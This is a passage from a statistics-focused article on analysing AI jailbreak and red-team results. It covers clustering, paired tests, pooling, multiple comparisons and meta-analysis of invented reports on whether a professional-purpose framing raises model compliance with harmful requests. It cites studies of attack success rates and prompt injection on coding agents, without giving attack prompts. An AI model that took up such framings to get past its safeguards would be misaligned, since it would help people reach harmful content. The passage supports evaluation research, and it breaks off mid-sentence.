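Miller derives the same limit by splitting the variance of an average score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to randomness in the answers. Repeated answers shrink only the second part. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

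Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. Temperature 0 removes the visible randomness but can make scores differ more between questions. In another of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions. A's single responses at temperature 0 therefore give no more precise evidence about other requests, and they describe the model only at that setting.

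Related questions cause the same problem as repeated answers. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for analysing model tests, cites that factor for repeated sampling of one item, though Miller measured it on different questions about the same passage. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical test pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the interval based on it would need to be twice as wide.

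In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, all 15 or so successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of 14 scenarios, which is an extreme case of clustering. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the 0.54% success rate would be 0.14 percentage points. Calculated from the 14 scenario averages, it is 0.54 points, almost four times as large. Even this correction is unreliable with so few scenarios, since an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate starts below zero. In simulations of small tests with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate less often than they should, with or without the correction for clustering.

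The value of repeated responses also depends on what is being estimated. We can learn a lot from 80 responses about how a model treats these eight exact requests, but for harmful requests in general the sample size is only eight. Those eight aren't a random sample either, because C's testers wrote the scenarios themselves. Miller's framework treats test questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population. With hand-written scenarios, that assumption is made for convenience, and the interval applies to other requests only to the extent that they resemble the ones tested.

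### When both conditions use the same scenarios

If a tester runs each request with and without the professional purpose, the results come in pairs, and neither condition can have easier requests than the other. The useful information is in the pairs where the two results differ.

In an invented example, 50 requests produce 25 successes with the framing and 18 without it. A test that treats the two sets of results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.23. But suppose the framing turned eight refusals into compliance and one compliant response into a refusal. McNemar's test uses only those nine changes and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. In this example, it gives a p-value of 0.02. If the same totals had come from 17 changes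 to compliance and ten to refusal, the p-value would be 0.18.

The gain in precision therefore depends on whether the same requests tend to succeed in both conditions. In the earlier thought experiment about A, with 40 framed successes and 10 plain ones on the same requests, the unpaired standard error of the 60-point contrast is 8 points. The paired standard error, which is the correct one in either case, is about 7 points if the framing only turned refusals into compliance and about 9 if it also turned five compliant responses into refusals.

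For paired results with a yes-or-no outcome, Bowyer and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method, but later work revised their advice. In Arawjo's simulations, the coverage of an older interval by Bonett and Price never fell below 91.7%, while that of the Bayesian method fell as low as 89%. The Bonett and Price interval is also much faster to compute.

C's testers wrote the two sets of requests separately, so the unpaired analysis is the correct one. Pairing would not have made the result statistically significant either. If the testers had used the same eight requests in both conditions and three had succeeded only with the framing, the mid-p value would have been 0.125. To get below 0.05, at least five requests would have had to change outcome, all in the same direction.

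### Partial pooling with the beta-binomial model

When results fall into many small groups, such as eight scenarios on each of several topics, estimating each group separately gives erratic rates, while merging them hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's rate towards the overall average, adjusting small groups the most.

The beta-binomial model is a standard way to do this. It assumes that each group j has its own true rate θⱼ, that the groups' rates follow a beta distribution, and that the number of successes yⱼ among nⱼ scenarios is binomial:

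θⱼ ~ Beta(a, b)

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ)

The estimate for a group is then

(yⱼ + a) / (nⱼ + a + b).

The prior works like a + b earlier observations, of which a were successes. If the prior has a mean of 20% and counts as ten observations, a is 2 and b is 8. The estimate of C's framed rate then becomes 5/18, or 28%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 50%. This interval is narrower than any in the earlier table for 3 of 8, but the extra precision comes entirely from the prior, and other priors give very different results.

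| Prior for C's framed rate | Worth 2 observations | Worth 10 | Worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 20% | 34% | 28% | 22% |
| Mean 60% | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The contrast between conditions is just as sensitive to the prior. If both conditions have a prior mean of 20%, weighted as ten observations, the plain rate becomes 11% and the contrast falls from 37.5 points to 17. If the prior mean for the framed condition is 60% instead, the contrast is 39 points. A shared prior pulls the contrast towards zero, but using different priors means assuming the effect that the analyst is trying to test.

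Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) unintentionally show how this can happen in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In their simulation, model B was truly slightly better than model A on one of three tasks. On that task B scored 115 out of 200 and A scored 100, and the models tied on the other two. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero. With strong priors the interval excluded zero, which Longjohn and colleagues present as the correct conclusion. But their priors, each worth about 4,000 answers, put A at 50% and B at 52.5%, so they favoured B before any test results were counted. If both models had a prior mean of 50%, the estimated difference would shrink from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.1.

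It is safer to estimate a and b from the groups themselves, but this requires enough groups to show how much true rates vary. C alone doesn't provide enough information. A report with eight scenarios on each of 20 topics could provide enough, though the analyst should still publish the raw counts and show the results under a few other priors.

The same statistical model can treat each scenario as a group and each response as a trial. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used it to predict performance over 60 attempts from five attempts per task. For each of 104 combinations of model and benchmark, they had 80 recorded attempts per task, and they compared predictions from five of those attempts with direct estimates from all 80. They allowed a mixture of up to four beta distributions, in case tasks fell into distinct groups such as easy and hard. They predicted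 both the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the average, over every budget from 1 to 60 attempts, of the chance of at least one success.

| Benchmark collection | Tasks | Average error, observed rates used directly | Average error, beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Trace) | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics (Math) | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

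The improvement was largest where there were thousands of tasks. On a set of 30 mathematics problems with five attempts each, the 95% intervals contained the 80-attempt figure for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 points wide, too wide to tell most of the models apart. When the recorded attempts already covered the target, simple counting was more accurate than the mixture.

The benchmarks tested reasoning, so these errors may not carry over to jailbreaks, where most scenarios might never succeed and a few might succeed often. The method also needs the number of successes for each scenario, which invented report D didn't record.

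### The highest of many cells

A jailbreak report often divides its results by model, topic and type of prompt into many cells with few scenarios in each. Picking out the highest success rate exaggerates it, as does reporting the best of several configurations. Suppose 20 conditions all have a true success rate of 20% and each is tested on eight scenarios. The highest observed rate will average about 49%, and there is a 99% chance that at least one condition reaches 3 in 8 (37.5%). With 50 scenarios each, the highest still averages 31%. If C's framed condition was the best of 20 tested, its 37.5% would be unremarkable even if the true rate was 20%.

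One solution is to widen every interval so that all of them together are likely to contain their true rates. Arawjo recommends Šidák's method for small samples. With 20 independent intervals, each needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/20), or 99.7%, for a 95% chance that all 20 contain their true rates. C's exact interval would widen from 9–76% to about 3–87%.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on the same 1,497 questions. It concluded that claims about the models' ranking hold up only if the analysis pairs their results by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

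In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 prompts once to each of seven open models, with 50 prompts from each of five families such as roleplay and hypothetical framing. They then compared every pair of models and found that 14 of the 21 pairs differed at p < 0.05. They state that they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

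If the models were all equally vulnerable, 21 tests would produce about one false alarm on average, so chance could explain some of the 14 significant differences but not all of them. The tests can be repeated from the published rates with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests to give 0.0024. Nine of the 14 differences remain significant, including all six comparisons with Mistral-7B, whose success rate was 62% while no other model exceeded 31%. The five that are no longer significant include Gemma2-9B against Llama-3.1-8B, at 26% and 18.4%.

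The tests also treat the 250 prompts as independent, but Niloy and Rahaman don't state how many distinct requests lie behind them. They describe 50 "prompt instances" in each family, covering violence, cybercrime and other harms. If the five families reworded the same 50 requests, and results for different versions of a request had a correlation of 0.2, the 250 prompts would be equivalent to about 139 independent ones for estimating one model's rate. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 83. The prompts are public, so an analyst could count the distinct requests before using the results. Ignoring this overlap makes the p-values too small, while ignoring the pairing between models probably makes them too large. Only an analysis of the individual results could show which effect is larger.

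Niloy and Rahaman compared defences using 20 prompts per model. On Mistral-7B, 12 attacks succeeded when each prompt was paraphrased first, against 10 without the defence. They rightly call this too small for a strong claim. Even if paraphrasing had produced two new successes and blocked none, a paired test would give a mid-p value of 0.25. A reminder to refuse harmful requests cut the successes from 10 to 2, which gives a p-value of 0.014 if the samples are treated as independent. That misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.006 for the eight comparisons (four defences on two models). If the eight blocked successes were the only changes, however, the paired test gives 0.004, which is below the threshold. Checking this requires prompt-level results, which the published percentages don't include.

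### One success, no successes and a striking cell

A single verified jailbreak proves that the model can fail but leaves the frequency of failure almost unknown. One success in 8 attempts is compatible with true rates from 0.3% to 53%, and one in 200 with rates up to 2.8%. Sending the successful prompt another 20 times would help a developer see whether the failure is reproducible, but it wouldn't show how many other requests succeed.

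A result of zero successes should always be reported with the number of distinct scenarios and an upper limit on the success rate. With no successes, the upper limit of an exact 95% interval is 37% for 8 scenarios and 7% for 50. Lowering it to 5% takes 72 scenarios, and lowering it to 1% takes 368. In Niloy and Rahaman's study, four of the seven models had no successes on 50 direct requests, so each could still comply with up to 7% of similar requests. The limit applies only to the number of attempts per request that the study tested.

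Testers should also be careful about stopping a test early when successes are rare. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once its estimates are precise enough. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues longer. In nine trial settings, early stopping removed 57% to 97% of the planned responses and changed the scores little. None of those settings had a rate below 1%, and Pilditch tested the wider interval separately.

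A very high result in a table deserves more attention the less likely it is that any cell would reach that level by chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 87.5% on cybercrime prompts and averaged about 26% in the other categories. If the guess about the sample size is right, 87.5% is 7 successes in 8. With a true rate of 26%, at least seven successes would occur in about one in 2,000 samples of eight. The chance of a result that high in at least one of seven categories is still below 0.4%, so cybercrime probably was a weak point. The size of the weakness is much less certain. The exact confidence interval runs from 47% to nearly 100%, and a prior with a mean of 26% and the weight of ten observations would lower the estimate to 53%.

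If someone notices an unusual cell only after looking through the table, that cell can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. The hypothesis still needs to be tested on new scenarios.

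## Combining the results, or declining to

The person who collected the invented reports can now pool all the contrasts into one number, pool only some of them, or describe them side by side without pooling them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes how much weight one source of evidence carries from whether several dissimilar sources together justify a conclusion. Checking each report carefully answers only the first question.

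Pooling makes sense if the average would mean something to a reader. Under the looser eligibility rule, A, B and C all estimate how much more often a model complies with framed requests than with a separately written set of plain ones, with one attempt per request, so their average would combine similar quantities. But it can't test the protocol's hypothesis, which was about every model, because the average could be large even if one model complied less with framed requests.

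Report D can't be included because it has no contrast. A plain rate from the other reports can't fill the gap, because they allowed one attempt and D allowed ten. A plain rate of 20% at one attempt could become anything from 20% to 89% at ten, so D's contrast could be anywhere from +50 to −19 points. D can still show that Model 4 complied with some framed requests, once a person has confirmed a few of the saved responses. It also gives a rate for an attacker with ten attempts, which none of the other reports measured.

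### Working out a pooled odds ratio

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from separate studies, often uses odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In report A the odds are 40/10 for framed scenarios and 10/40 for plain ones, so the odds ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio is different from the ratio of success rates, which in A is 80% / 20% = 4.

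Analysts pool the logarithms of odds ratios, because these are closer to a normal distribution and treat a doubling and a halving of the odds as equally large. The variance of a log odds ratio is approximately

v = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d,

where a and b are the framed successes and failures, and c and d the plain ones. For A this is 1/40 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/40 = 0.25.

Report C has no plain successes, so calculating its odds ratio would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to all four of its counts, which gives (3.5 × 8.5) / (5.5 × 0.5) = 10.8. The result depends heavily on the amount added, since adding 0.1 instead would give 49. But adding the smaller amount also raises the variance, so C has little influence on the average either way.

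| Invented report | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Variance | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.0 | 2.77 | 0.25 | 4.00 (63%) | 1.52 (52%) |
| B | 3.3 | 1.19 | 0.51 | 1.94 (31%) | 1.08 (37%) |
| C | 10.8 | 2.38 | 2.59 | 0.39 (6%) | 0.33 (11%) |

A fixed-effect analysis assumes that one true odds ratio applies to all three reports and that they differ only by chance. It weights each report by w = 1/v, so precise results count for more. The pooled log odds ratio is

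(4.00 × 2.77 + 1.94 × 1.19 + 0.39 × 2.38) / 6.33 = 2.26,

which is an odds ratio of 9.6, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 21.

The three reports used different models, requests and graders, so a single true odds ratio is hard to believe. Cochran's Q measures how far the results lie from the pooled value, in units of their own uncertainty:

Q = Σ w (y − 2.26)² = 1.05 + 2.25 + 0.01 = 3.30,

where y is each report's log odds ratio. If only chance separated the reports, Q would average 2, one less than the number of reports. The excess, as a share of Q, is called I-squared, and here it is (3.30 − 2) / 3.30 = 39%. The p-value for Q is 0.19, which many readers would take as permission to ignore the differences. But with three reports this test would miss all but very large differences.

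A random-effects analysis lets every report have its own true odds ratio and estimates their average. It needs the variance of the true log odds ratios between reports, called τ². A common estimate, by DerSimonian and Laird, is

τ² = (Q − 2) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 1.30 / (6.33 − 3.15) = 0.41.

Adding τ² = 0.41 to each report's variance, v, gives new weights of 1/(v + τ²). These are more even because τ² is the same for every report and larger samples can't reduce it. The pooled log odds ratio becomes 2.14, which is an odds ratio of 8.5. At that ratio, a plain success rate of 20% would correspond to a framed rate of 68%.

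### Why the choice of interval alters the conclusion

The standard error of the random-effects average is 1/√2.94, or 0.58. The ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, which gives odds ratios from 2.7 to 27 and a p-value of 0.0002. On this analysis, framed requests clearly succeed more often.

That interval treats τ² as if it were known to be 0.41, but three reports are far too few to estimate it precisely. A standard method gives an interval for τ² from 0 to about 26. At the upper end, the odds ratios of different models would routinely differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

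The Hartung-Knapp interval partly allows for this. It calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the reports around the average, and replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution, which is larger when there are few reports (4.30 for three). The standard error falls slightly, to 0.52, but the interval still widens to 0.9–81, which includes an odds ratio of 1, and the p-value rises to 0.055.

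An author could therefore report either a highly significant effect or no significant effect from the same 156 scenarios, though a p-value of 0.055 isn't evidence of no effect. The Hartung-Knapp interval can be wider than necessary when there are few reports, but the ordinary interval assumes τ² is known, and here it isn't. The protocol should name the method in advance, and the write-up should give both intervals if they disagree.

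Both intervals concern the average. Someone about to deploy a different model wants to know what will happen with that one, and a prediction interval answers that question by adding the variation between reports to the uncertainty of the average:

2.14 ± 4.30 × √(0.41 + 0.34).

The prediction interval runs from an odds ratio of 0.2 to about 350. If the next model complied with 20% of plain requests, it could comply with anywhere from 5% to 99% of framed ones. An older convention uses a multiplier of 12.7 for three reports and gives an interval from about 0.0001 to 500,000. Strictly, the prediction is for the next report, with a new grader and new requests as well as a new model, because the three reports never changed one of these without the others.

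Real effects can vary enough between models for such an interval to matter. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) compared text-only prompts with prompts that also included images. Adding up its published coefficients gives an odds ratio in favour of text-only prompts of about 11 for GPT-4o, 3 for Claude 3.5 and 1.2 for Pixtral 12B. For Qwen VL Plus it is about 0.4, so text-only prompts worked less well there. Averaging the four log odds ratios gives an odds ratio of 2, which doesn't match the result for any of the four models.

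More scenarios per report would not narrow the prediction interval much. Even if A, B and C had each tested an unlimited number of scenarios and τ² was still 0.41, the Hartung-Knapp interval for the average would run from about a fifth of the pooled odds ratio to five times it. With ten such reports, that factor of 5 would fall to 1.6. Hardy and colleagues found a similar benefit from testing AI agents on more benchmarks. They projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, where the maximum is 1.

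### What weights can't repair

Report A supplies 100 of the 156 scenarios and more than half of the weight in either analysis. Its grader is also the most likely to count a polite, useless answer as a success. Inverse-variance weighting, like weighting by sample size, gives more weight to precise estimates even if they are biased.

If A's testers had run ten times as many scenarios and found the same percentages, A's share of the fixed-effect weight would rise from 63% to 94%, and the pooled odds ratio would be 14.8, with an interval from 11 to 20. But if the keyword rule had wrongly passed 70% of the failures among framed responses, as in one of the earlier corrections, A's true odds ratio would be 10, which is outside that interval.

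Some analysts try to fix this by multiplying each report's weight by a quality score. Halving A's random-effects weight lowers the pooled odds ratio from 8.5 to 6.8, and cutting it to a tenth lowers the ratio to 4.9. The data don't determine whether using a keyword rule should reduce a report's weight to a half or a tenth, so an author who has seen the results can pick almost any answer between 4.0 and 8.5. The scores also combine different faults into one number. A missing transcript, a small sample and a lenient grader might lower a report's score by the same amount, though only the lenient grader biases the result in a predictable direction.

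A worse problem is that a lower weight reduces a bias without removing it. With half its weight, A still contributes 35% of the average, so 35% of any error in its log odds ratio remains in the average. If A's result is wrong by a known amount, the analyst should correct it. If the amount is unknown, the analyst can show how the answer changes over a plausible range of errors, or leave A out and explain why.

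Correcting for grader error also changes the weights, and for a better reason than a quality score does. Correcting A for a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.15 in both conditions raises its odds ratio from 16 to 65. It also raises the variance from 0.25 to 1.67, because the corrected plain rate is close to zero, where small errors change the odds a lot. A's share of the random-effects weight then drops from 52% to 30%.

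Using the hand-labelled responses of several reports to estimate one correction for all of them could bias the results. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, warn that averaging corrections across tasks produces bias as soon as the grader's errors differ even mildly between tasks. Their method uses the other tasks to estimate how the grader's scores relate to human labels, but corrects each task with its own labels. They prove that, with large samples, this improves on the best existing method only if the relationship is more complicated than a shift and a change of scale. A keyword rule returns only two values, and any adjustment to two values is a shift and a change of scale, so their method would not bring that improvement to A's grades.

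### Sensitivity analyses

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with one decision changed. The intervals in the corrected rows below are too narrow because they don't include uncertainty about the grader's assumed error rates.

| Analysis of the invented reports | Pooled odds ratio | Ordinary 95% interval | Hartung-Knapp 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 8.5 | 2.7 to 27 | 0.9 to 81 |
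| Without A, and so without keyword grading | 4.0 | 1.1 to 14 | 0.01 to 1,100 |
| Without B | 15.5 | 6.1 to 39 | 3.8 to 63 |
| Without C | 7.9 | 1.7 to 37 | 0.0003 to 180,000 |
| A corrected, same error rates in both conditions | 10.5 | 1.6 to 70 | 0.2 to 510 |
| A corrected, false positive rate of 0.70 for framed responses | 4.6 | 1.4 to 15 | 0.9 to 23 |

The pooled odds ratio ranges from 4.0 to 15.5, depending on which reports the author trusts. Every estimate is above 1, so the direction of the effect depends less on that choice.

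The Hartung-Knapp interval excludes 1 only when B is left out, and that interval is too narrow to rely on. A and C happen to have nearly the same log odds ratio, closer together than results this imprecise normally are, which makes the Hartung-Knapp standard error misleadingly small. A common safeguard is to use the ordinary standard error whenever it is larger. This would widen the interval to 0.04–6,700 without B and to 0.7–105 for all three reports.

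Excluding keyword grading is the same analysis here as leaving out report A, because no other report used keywords. If the result changes, the author can't tell whether the grader, the model or the list of requests was responsible. The exclusion is still worth making because the keyword rule and the rubric disagreed widely about the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Maple and colleagues found a limitation in their evaluator and left a whole category of attacks, called content framing and deception, out of their quantitative results. They state this openly, which is much better than publishing a number they distrusted. But judging by its name, that category is the closest to the hypothesis about professional purposes, so leaving it out removes the part of the MLCommons results most relevant to this question.

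Analysts can also vary the scale of the analysis. In percentage points instead of odds ratios, the random-effects average is 44 points, with a Hartung-Knapp interval from −3 to +90. The conclusion is the same, but I-squared rises from 39% to 61%, so whether heterogeneity is described as "moderate" or "substantial" depends partly on the scale.

The testers in A, B and C all wrote the framed and plain requests separately, and none of these analyses corrects that flaw. If the framed requests were milder in every report, every version of the calculation would contain the same error.

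### What a hierarchical model adds

The meta-analysis above uses four counts from each report. A hierarchical model uses the result for every scenario and estimates several sources of variation at once. For the invented question it might be

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ × framed + model + scenario + grader + (framed × model),

where p is the probability of success, logit(p) is the logarithm of its odds, and "framed" is 1 for framed requests and 0 for plain ones. The terms for model, scenario and grader let some models comply more, some requests succeed more easily and some graders pass more responses. The last term lets the effect of framing differ between models. The analysis partially pools the effects of individual models, as the beta-binomial model does with groups of scenarios.

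Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a framework of this kind, *HiBayES*, at the UK AI Security Institute. They model AI test results as responses nested within questions, subdomains and domains, and estimate all these levels and the differences between models at the same time. They argue that averaging the results before analysis, as a t-test requires, discards information about where the uncertainty comes from and tends to produce overconfident claims. They recommend the approach particularly for tests with fewer than 20 data points. A drawback is that the analyst has to choose priors and check that the fitting procedure worked.

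Pilditch used a hierarchical meta-analysis to pool nine trial settings of his early-stopping software. The settings all came from one experiment with one procedure, which made them much easier to pool than four unrelated reports. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimate from a bootstrap that also accounted for the grouping. According to the abstract, hierarchical models are still largely absent from AI evaluation.

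Researchers have fitted similar models to attack results. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, the log odds of success varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.92. If one prompt succeeds half the time, a prompt one standard deviation easier succeeds 87% of the time, and one a standard deviation harder succeeds 13% of the time. The standard deviation between participants was only 0.66. If requests differ this much in general, a set of eight, like the one in report C, could well be an easy or a hard one.

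*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analysed about 20,800 attack results from five target models. Its statistical model predicted success from properties of the red teamers' instructions, with additional effects for the target model, the template and the domain of risk. Adding the target model raised the variance of the predictions from 0.228 to 0.293, whereas adding template and domain raised it only to 0.243. The study could separate these influences because it broke down each target's results by domain and instruction.

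The invented reports have no such overlap. Each has one model and one grader, so the labels "Model 1", "keyword rule" and "report A" all mark the same 100 results. A's large contrast could come from Model 1 responding strongly to framing or from the keyword rule misjudging framed responses, and the choice between these explanations would depend only on the priors. The same is true of the 35-point gap between A and B. It would be more honest to merge the terms for model and grader into a single term for the report. The result would be very close to the random-effects meta-analysis, though it would handle C's zero without adding 0.5.

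Even a large sample can contain too few comparable cases. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) examined whether unsafe actions in 15,960 attacks on AI agents depended on whether the attack arrived in a response from an online service or in a local file. Only one attack method used both, and it supplied 195 test pairs with service responses and 12 with local files. After adjustment for the method and the type of risk, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds to a doubling.

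Missing records also limit what the invented reports could contribute. According to its documentation, the *HiBayES* software is designed for logs from Inspect, a program for running AI tests. Report B has no transcripts, so the analyst could only reconstruct 40 yes-or-no results from the totals, without knowing which request produced which result.

### Summarising without a pooled number

Reviewers who decline to pool results still have to synthesise them. Under the SWiM ("synthesis without meta-analysis") guideline, which Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues published in 2020, they should explain how they grouped the studies, which common measure they used, how they summarised the results and why they gave some priority over others. They should also examine why results differ and match their conclusions to the method. Reviewers who say they will compare effect sizes, for example, shouldn't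 switch to listing p-values.

For the invented reports the common measure could be the framed rate minus the plain rate.

| Invented report | Framed minus plain (95% interval) | Grader | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +60 points (42 to 72) | Keyword rule | May pass vague answers, especially to framed requests |
| B | +25 points (−4 to 49) | Unspecified language model | No transcripts, so nobody can check the grades |
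| C | +37.5 points (−3 to 69) | One person | Eight scenarios per condition, and two more dropped |
| D | No contrast | Classifier | 70% of framed scenarios, best of ten attempts |

This table is a better main result for these reports than an odds ratio of 8.5 because it keeps the doubts beside the numbers and doesn't imply that the three contrasts estimate the same quantity. The range from 25 to 60 points is also easy to state, but it ignores the sampling error in its end points and can only widen as more reports are added.

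Another option is a sign test, which counts only the direction of each contrast. All three contrasts are positive. If positive and negative contrasts were equally likely, all three would point the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)³, so the two-sided p-value is 0.25. Five out of five would give 0.06. Six is the smallest number of contrasts that can give a p-value below 0.05, and only if all six agree. If A and B suggested the hypothesis, only C tests it, and one positive result has a two-sided p-value of 1. The sign test treats A's 60-point rise the same as a half-point rise, so it can support a claim about direction but not about size.

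Counting significant results is more misleading. A's contrast is highly significant, while B and C have p-values of 0.18 and 0.20. A reader who relies on this count would conclude that two of the three studies are evidence against the hypothesis, although the estimates from B and C are in the same direction as A's and their intervals include large effects.

Adding more small reports makes vote counting worse. Suppose ten teams each repeated the experiment in report C, and the true rates were the 37.5% and 0% found in that report. Each team would have a 14% chance of a significant result, so probably only one or two teams would get one. There is less than a one in 1,000 chance that most of them would. A vote count would therefore almost always miss a real effect, while a meta-analysis of the same ten reports would probably detect it.

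### A published synthesis described as a meta-analysis

Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe part of their survey, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, as a meta-analysis. They synthesise findings on attacks against AI tools that write and run code. In the abstract, they conclude from 78 studies that success rates against the best defences "exceed 85%" when attackers adapt to them.

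Maloyan and Namiot do some of the groundwork for combining results. They give their databases, search terms and inclusion criteria, and report that 183 initial results yielded 78 sources. They also state that they ran no replications, and they warn readers about a developer's figures for its own model. However, their abstract dates the studies to 2021–2026, while their methodology section restricts the search to January 2024 to December 2025. The abstract also counts 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the list of contributions gives 31 and 12.

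The headline is based on far fewer than 78 studies. According to the methodology section, the rates come primarily from three sources, which measured different things. One reported that at least 85% of attacks compromised at least one platform, a figure that can only rise as testers add platforms. Another found more than 30 software vulnerabilities, which is a count without a denominator. The third, by Nasr and colleagues, tested defences against adaptive attacks. Maloyan and Namiot list bypass rates for six of these defences of 93%, 91%, 89%, 85%, 82% and 78%, three of which don't exceed 85%.

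A pooled estimate would have needed the number of trials behind each rate, a common definition of success and a measure of how much the studies disagree. The methodology section describes none of these, nor any weights. The six rates also come from a single investigation, so their spread reflects differences between defences and can't show how results vary between research teams. "Structured review" would be a more accurate name. An appropriate headline would be that, in one study, attacks bypassed six defences at rates from 78% to 93%.

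The label "meta-analysis" can mislead once others repeat it. *Prompt injection explained*, a page from the security company Vectra AI, cites "a meta-analysis of 78 studies" for success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% in AI agents that run commands automatically. The count of 78 matches the survey by Maloyan and Namiot, but the same range appears in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), where it covers five programming scenarios in one mode of the code editor Cursor. A synthesis that included both the Vectra AI page and the original experiment would count that experiment twice, and would probably give the second copy the weight of 78 studies.

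## From a shared pattern to a claim about its cause

A pooled effect measures how much more often, on average, models comply with framed requests than with plain ones. The invented hypothesis also claims that all models comply more often for the same reason. Adding scenarios would make the average more precise but wouldn't test that claim, because the calculation uses only counts of successes and failures, and different mixtures of causes could produce the same counts.

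Similar success rates are even weaker evidence. In the MLCommons test, the rates of unsafe responses under attack differed by at most about eight percentage points across the eleven hazards. Maple and colleagues also calculated how much the attacks changed the rate compared with plain requests, and this ranged from −2.64 to 15.11 points. The rates under attack were similar even though the attacks had raised the rate a lot for some hazards and lowered it for at least one.

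"The same reason" could mean two things. Similar training may have taught all the models to trust people who mention their work, or the same internal step may fail in each model when a user mentions their work. Two models could share the habit without the same step failing in both, so the evidence for each claim is different.

### Rival explanations

The contrasts in invented reports A, B and C have at least five possible explanations other than a common mechanism. For each, the table gives a prediction that doesn't follow from the common-mechanism hypothesis.

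| Rival explanation | How it could produce the contrasts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grading of framed responses | Models answer framed requests with polite generalities, which the grader counts as help | The contrast shrinks when a person who can't see the prompts re-grades the responses |
| Milder requests | The testers wrote the framed requests separately and made them less harmful | The gap remains after someone deletes the professional purpose from the framed requests |
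| Longer prompts | Any extra text makes refusal less likely | An irrelevant sentence of the same length raises compliance as much |
| Different defects in different models | One model trusts job titles, another responds to technical vocabulary | Removing one element of the framing ends the effect in one model and not in another |
| Selective reporting | Teams that found no effect published nothing | Tests that teams announce in advance find smaller contrasts, or none |

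These explanations can combine. A's contrast could come mostly from its keyword rule, B's from milder requests and C's from chance. The three reports would then agree without sharing a cause. Nguyen and colleagues found with the translation attacks that grading alone can produce a gap as large as A's.

Different models could also plausibly have different defects. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models with the same software and grader. Half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the average success rate was 9.13%. Yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%. Against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, every attack succeeded at least half the time. Fang and colleagues conclude that different attacks can expose distinct failures. However, the same pattern would appear if all the models began with one shared weakness and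 their developers then trained them against different attacks.

A low success rate can mislead in the same way. Maple and colleagues found that attacks that give a request a legitimate-looking frame, or ask for structured output, tended to succeed more often than attacks that change only the request's surface form. This supports the invented hypothesis less than it seems to, because some of the surface changes encode the request, and a model that can't decode it will respond harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility and add that the ranking of attacks depends on the models, requests and grader.

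### How far three positive reports should move a belief

Bayes' theorem shows how little agreement between reports proves when the rivals predict it too. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief in a common mechanism and a 70% belief in separate causes, which here include all the rivals. If there is a common mechanism, the chance that all three contrasts are positive is 0.9. If the causes are separate, it is 0.7, because each rival also tends to produce positive contrasts. After seeing three positive contrasts, the belief in a common mechanism should be

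(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%.

The three reports have moved the belief by about six points. Now suppose a new test would give a certain result with probability 0.8 under a common mechanism and 0.1 under separate causes. If that result appears, the belief becomes

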